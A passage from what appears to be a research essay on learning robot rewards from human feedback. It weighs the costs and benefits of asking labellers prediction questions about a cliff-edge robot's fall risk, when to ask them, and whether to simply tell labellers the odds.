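| Ask all 20 in a pilot with 30 other people | 150 minutes | $37.50 |
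| Ask everyone the one question that could change the decision | 50 minutes | $12.50 |
| Ask that question, and ask again after half of the answers | 75 minutes | $18.75 |

Asking everyone the prediction questions is necessary when the robot will behave differently for different people and their choices don't reveal which group they belong to. But many systems learn a single reward function from all their labellers, and for those it may be enough to know how common each belief is.

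Suppose 90% of people believe 0.2 and the robot must treat everyone the same way. A system that assumes people know the true odds will calculate a loss of 1,200 for everyone and take the detour, which adds 3 steps. The average expected loss from taking the edge is actually 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.74 steps. A pilot or a random subsample could reveal this, because the edge is the better route for the group whenever more than about 79% of people believe 0.2. If the robot could treat people individually, asking everyone would reduce the average loss further, to 0.84 steps.

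A subsample has an advantage over a pilot, because the same people answer the prediction questions and give preference feedback. The researcher can then check whether something known about everyone, such as experience with robots, predicts their beliefs. The people who aren't asked also serve as a control group. A pilot is useful earlier, for finding which questions get varied answers and dropping the rest.

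Researchers can save more by asking only about transitions that could reverse a preference. When everyone switches at 12 steps and the detour adds 3, the edge is better for a person if 0.01 × 12 / p is less than 3, so p must be above 0.04. We could therefore just ask, "Would the robot fall on more than 4 trips in 100?" But the answer is only useful for this decision. If tomorrow's detour adds 6 steps, the threshold drops to 0.02, and someone who said no today might be on either side of it. The number in the question may also influence the answer.

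### Choosing the next question as answers come in

Active preference learning chooses each comparison based on people's earlier answers. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) notes that a single comparison carries little information, and has the robot pick the comparison expected to provide the most. The same approach could be used to choose between comparisons and prediction questions.

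Researchers measure this information in bits. Learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true gives one bit. Another trip past the cliff gives no information about which of the two groups a person belongs to, while a truthful prediction gives one bit and a prediction that is wrong 10% of the time gives about 0.53 bits.

*Beyond Labels* (2026) divides the information expected from a question by the time people will likely take to answer it. A slow but informative question can therefore score lower than a quick one. The prediction question would take 15 seconds and give about 0.035 bits per second. The statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests choosing which annotator to ask as well as which comparison to show, because some annotators are more reliable than others. It would make sense to ask for predictions first from people whose feedback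 depends most on what they believe about falls.

Careful selection of comparisons matters most when the annotation budget is small. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that choosing pairs by expected information worked best on small budgets, while a different method did better when the number of annotations was almost unlimited. Careful selection can also make the task easier. In *CRED* (2026), people made only six comparisons per robot task and rated those designed by the new method 6 out of 7 for ease, compared with 4.5 and 5 for two other methods.

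Applying these methods directly causes two problems. First, a system that models people as knowing the true dynamics has no uncertainty about their beliefs, so it will never choose a prediction question. Second, an answer can be informative without improving the decision. An answer that is wrong 21% of the time gives about a quarter of a bit, but on its own it can't improve the robot's choice of route. A system that chose questions by their expected effect on the decision would include this one only if there were room for a follow-up.

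### Asking before or after the feedback

Small changes in wording can affect feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with questions such as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In some settings, this significantly shifted people's preferences towards the way of judging the researchers intended. Asking a prediction question just before a comparison could shift preferences in a similar way.

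Asking afterwards protects the feedback, but it isn't always the better choice. Suppose someone acts on a risk of 0.2 and has a loss of 60 steps, and the question makes them picture the fall. This could affect them in two ways:

- **It raises the believed risk to 0.25.** If we ask first, they switch at 15 steps and say 25 in 100, and 15 / 0.25 gives the correct loss of 60. If we ask afterwards, they have already switched at 12, and 12 / 0.25 gives 48.
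- **It makes them mind a fall more, raising the loss to 75.** If we ask first, they switch at 15 steps and say 20 in 100, and we get a loss of 75. If we ask afterwards, 12 / 0.2 gives 60, the loss they had before we asked.

So asking first is better if the question changes the belief, and asking afterwards is better if it changes how much people care. People asked afterwards may also be tired, justify the choices they have just made, or have changed their beliefs while watching the recordings.

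A researcher who doesn't know which effect to expect can randomly assign people, as in the wheel experiment, to answer the prediction questions before the feedback, after it, or not at all. Comparing the first two groups also shows whether giving feedback changes what people predict.

A control group needs to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 16 / d² people. That is 64 people for a difference of half a standard deviation, but about 550 for a difference of 0.17, which Shaheen and colleagues found between the first and third games. Researchers would need fewer people if everyone made a few comparisons before any questions, because they could then measure how each person's choices changed.

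### Spending the money on informing labellers

A sceptic could argue that if researchers know the true chance of a fall, they should tell people instead of asking what they think it is. Reading "1 trip in 100 ends in a fall" takes less time than answering a question. If people accept that figure, researchers don't need to model false beliefs.

In the cliff example, telling people can also be safer than asking. Suppose 20% of the people who believe 0.2 ignore what we tell them, and everyone else accepts it. Those who ignore it still switch at 12 steps, so the robot gives them an unnecessary detour and the gain falls from 1.2 steps to 0.96. If we ask once instead and 20% of people answer wrongly, the gain is only 0.06 steps, because some of the wrong answers send the robot along the edge for people who have good reason to avoid it.

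People don't have to fully accept the figure. Someone with a loss of 60 will choose the edge over today's 3-step detour once they believe the risk is below 0.05. The danger is reassuring people too much. If 10% of those with a loss of 1,200 come away believing the risk is below 0.0025, they will choose the edge too, which lowers the gain by 0.45 steps.

The case against adding prediction questions is strongest when researchers know the true dynamics, can explain them in a few sentences, and haven't collected the feedback yet. People must also understand and accept the explanation without it changing how much they care about the outcome. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recommends telling labellers about an agent's known limitations, but warns that some of this information may require technical expertise.

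Teaching people doesn't always work, even in a simple world. Everyone in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned the rules of the grid by controlling a vehicle on practice maps, yet the researchers still had to drop more than half of the people in one experiment. Some of them may have been inattentive rather than confused, but an explanation won't help inattentive people either. Teaching people a particular way to judge routes roughly doubled the length of the session and raised the pay to $7.50. When people applied the harder of two such methods in a new grid world, the training had no significant effect on their preferences, and they found it harder to concentrate than people who had learned the easier one.

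If the engineers don't yet know how often the robot falls, they can't give people a reliable figure. They can still ask people how often they think it falls, work out the loss from the answer, and combine that loss with the true chance of a fall once they have measured it.

Researchers who tell people the odds still need to check whether people believe them. If someone still orders detours of up to 12 steps after hearing the true odds, they may consider a fall as bad as 1,200 extra steps, or they may not believe the odds. Asking them to repeat the figure won't show which, because people can repeat "1 in 100" without believing it. It would be better to describe a slightly different ledge, where the researcher knows the odds but hasn't shared them, and ask a random tenth of the labellers how often the robot would fall there.
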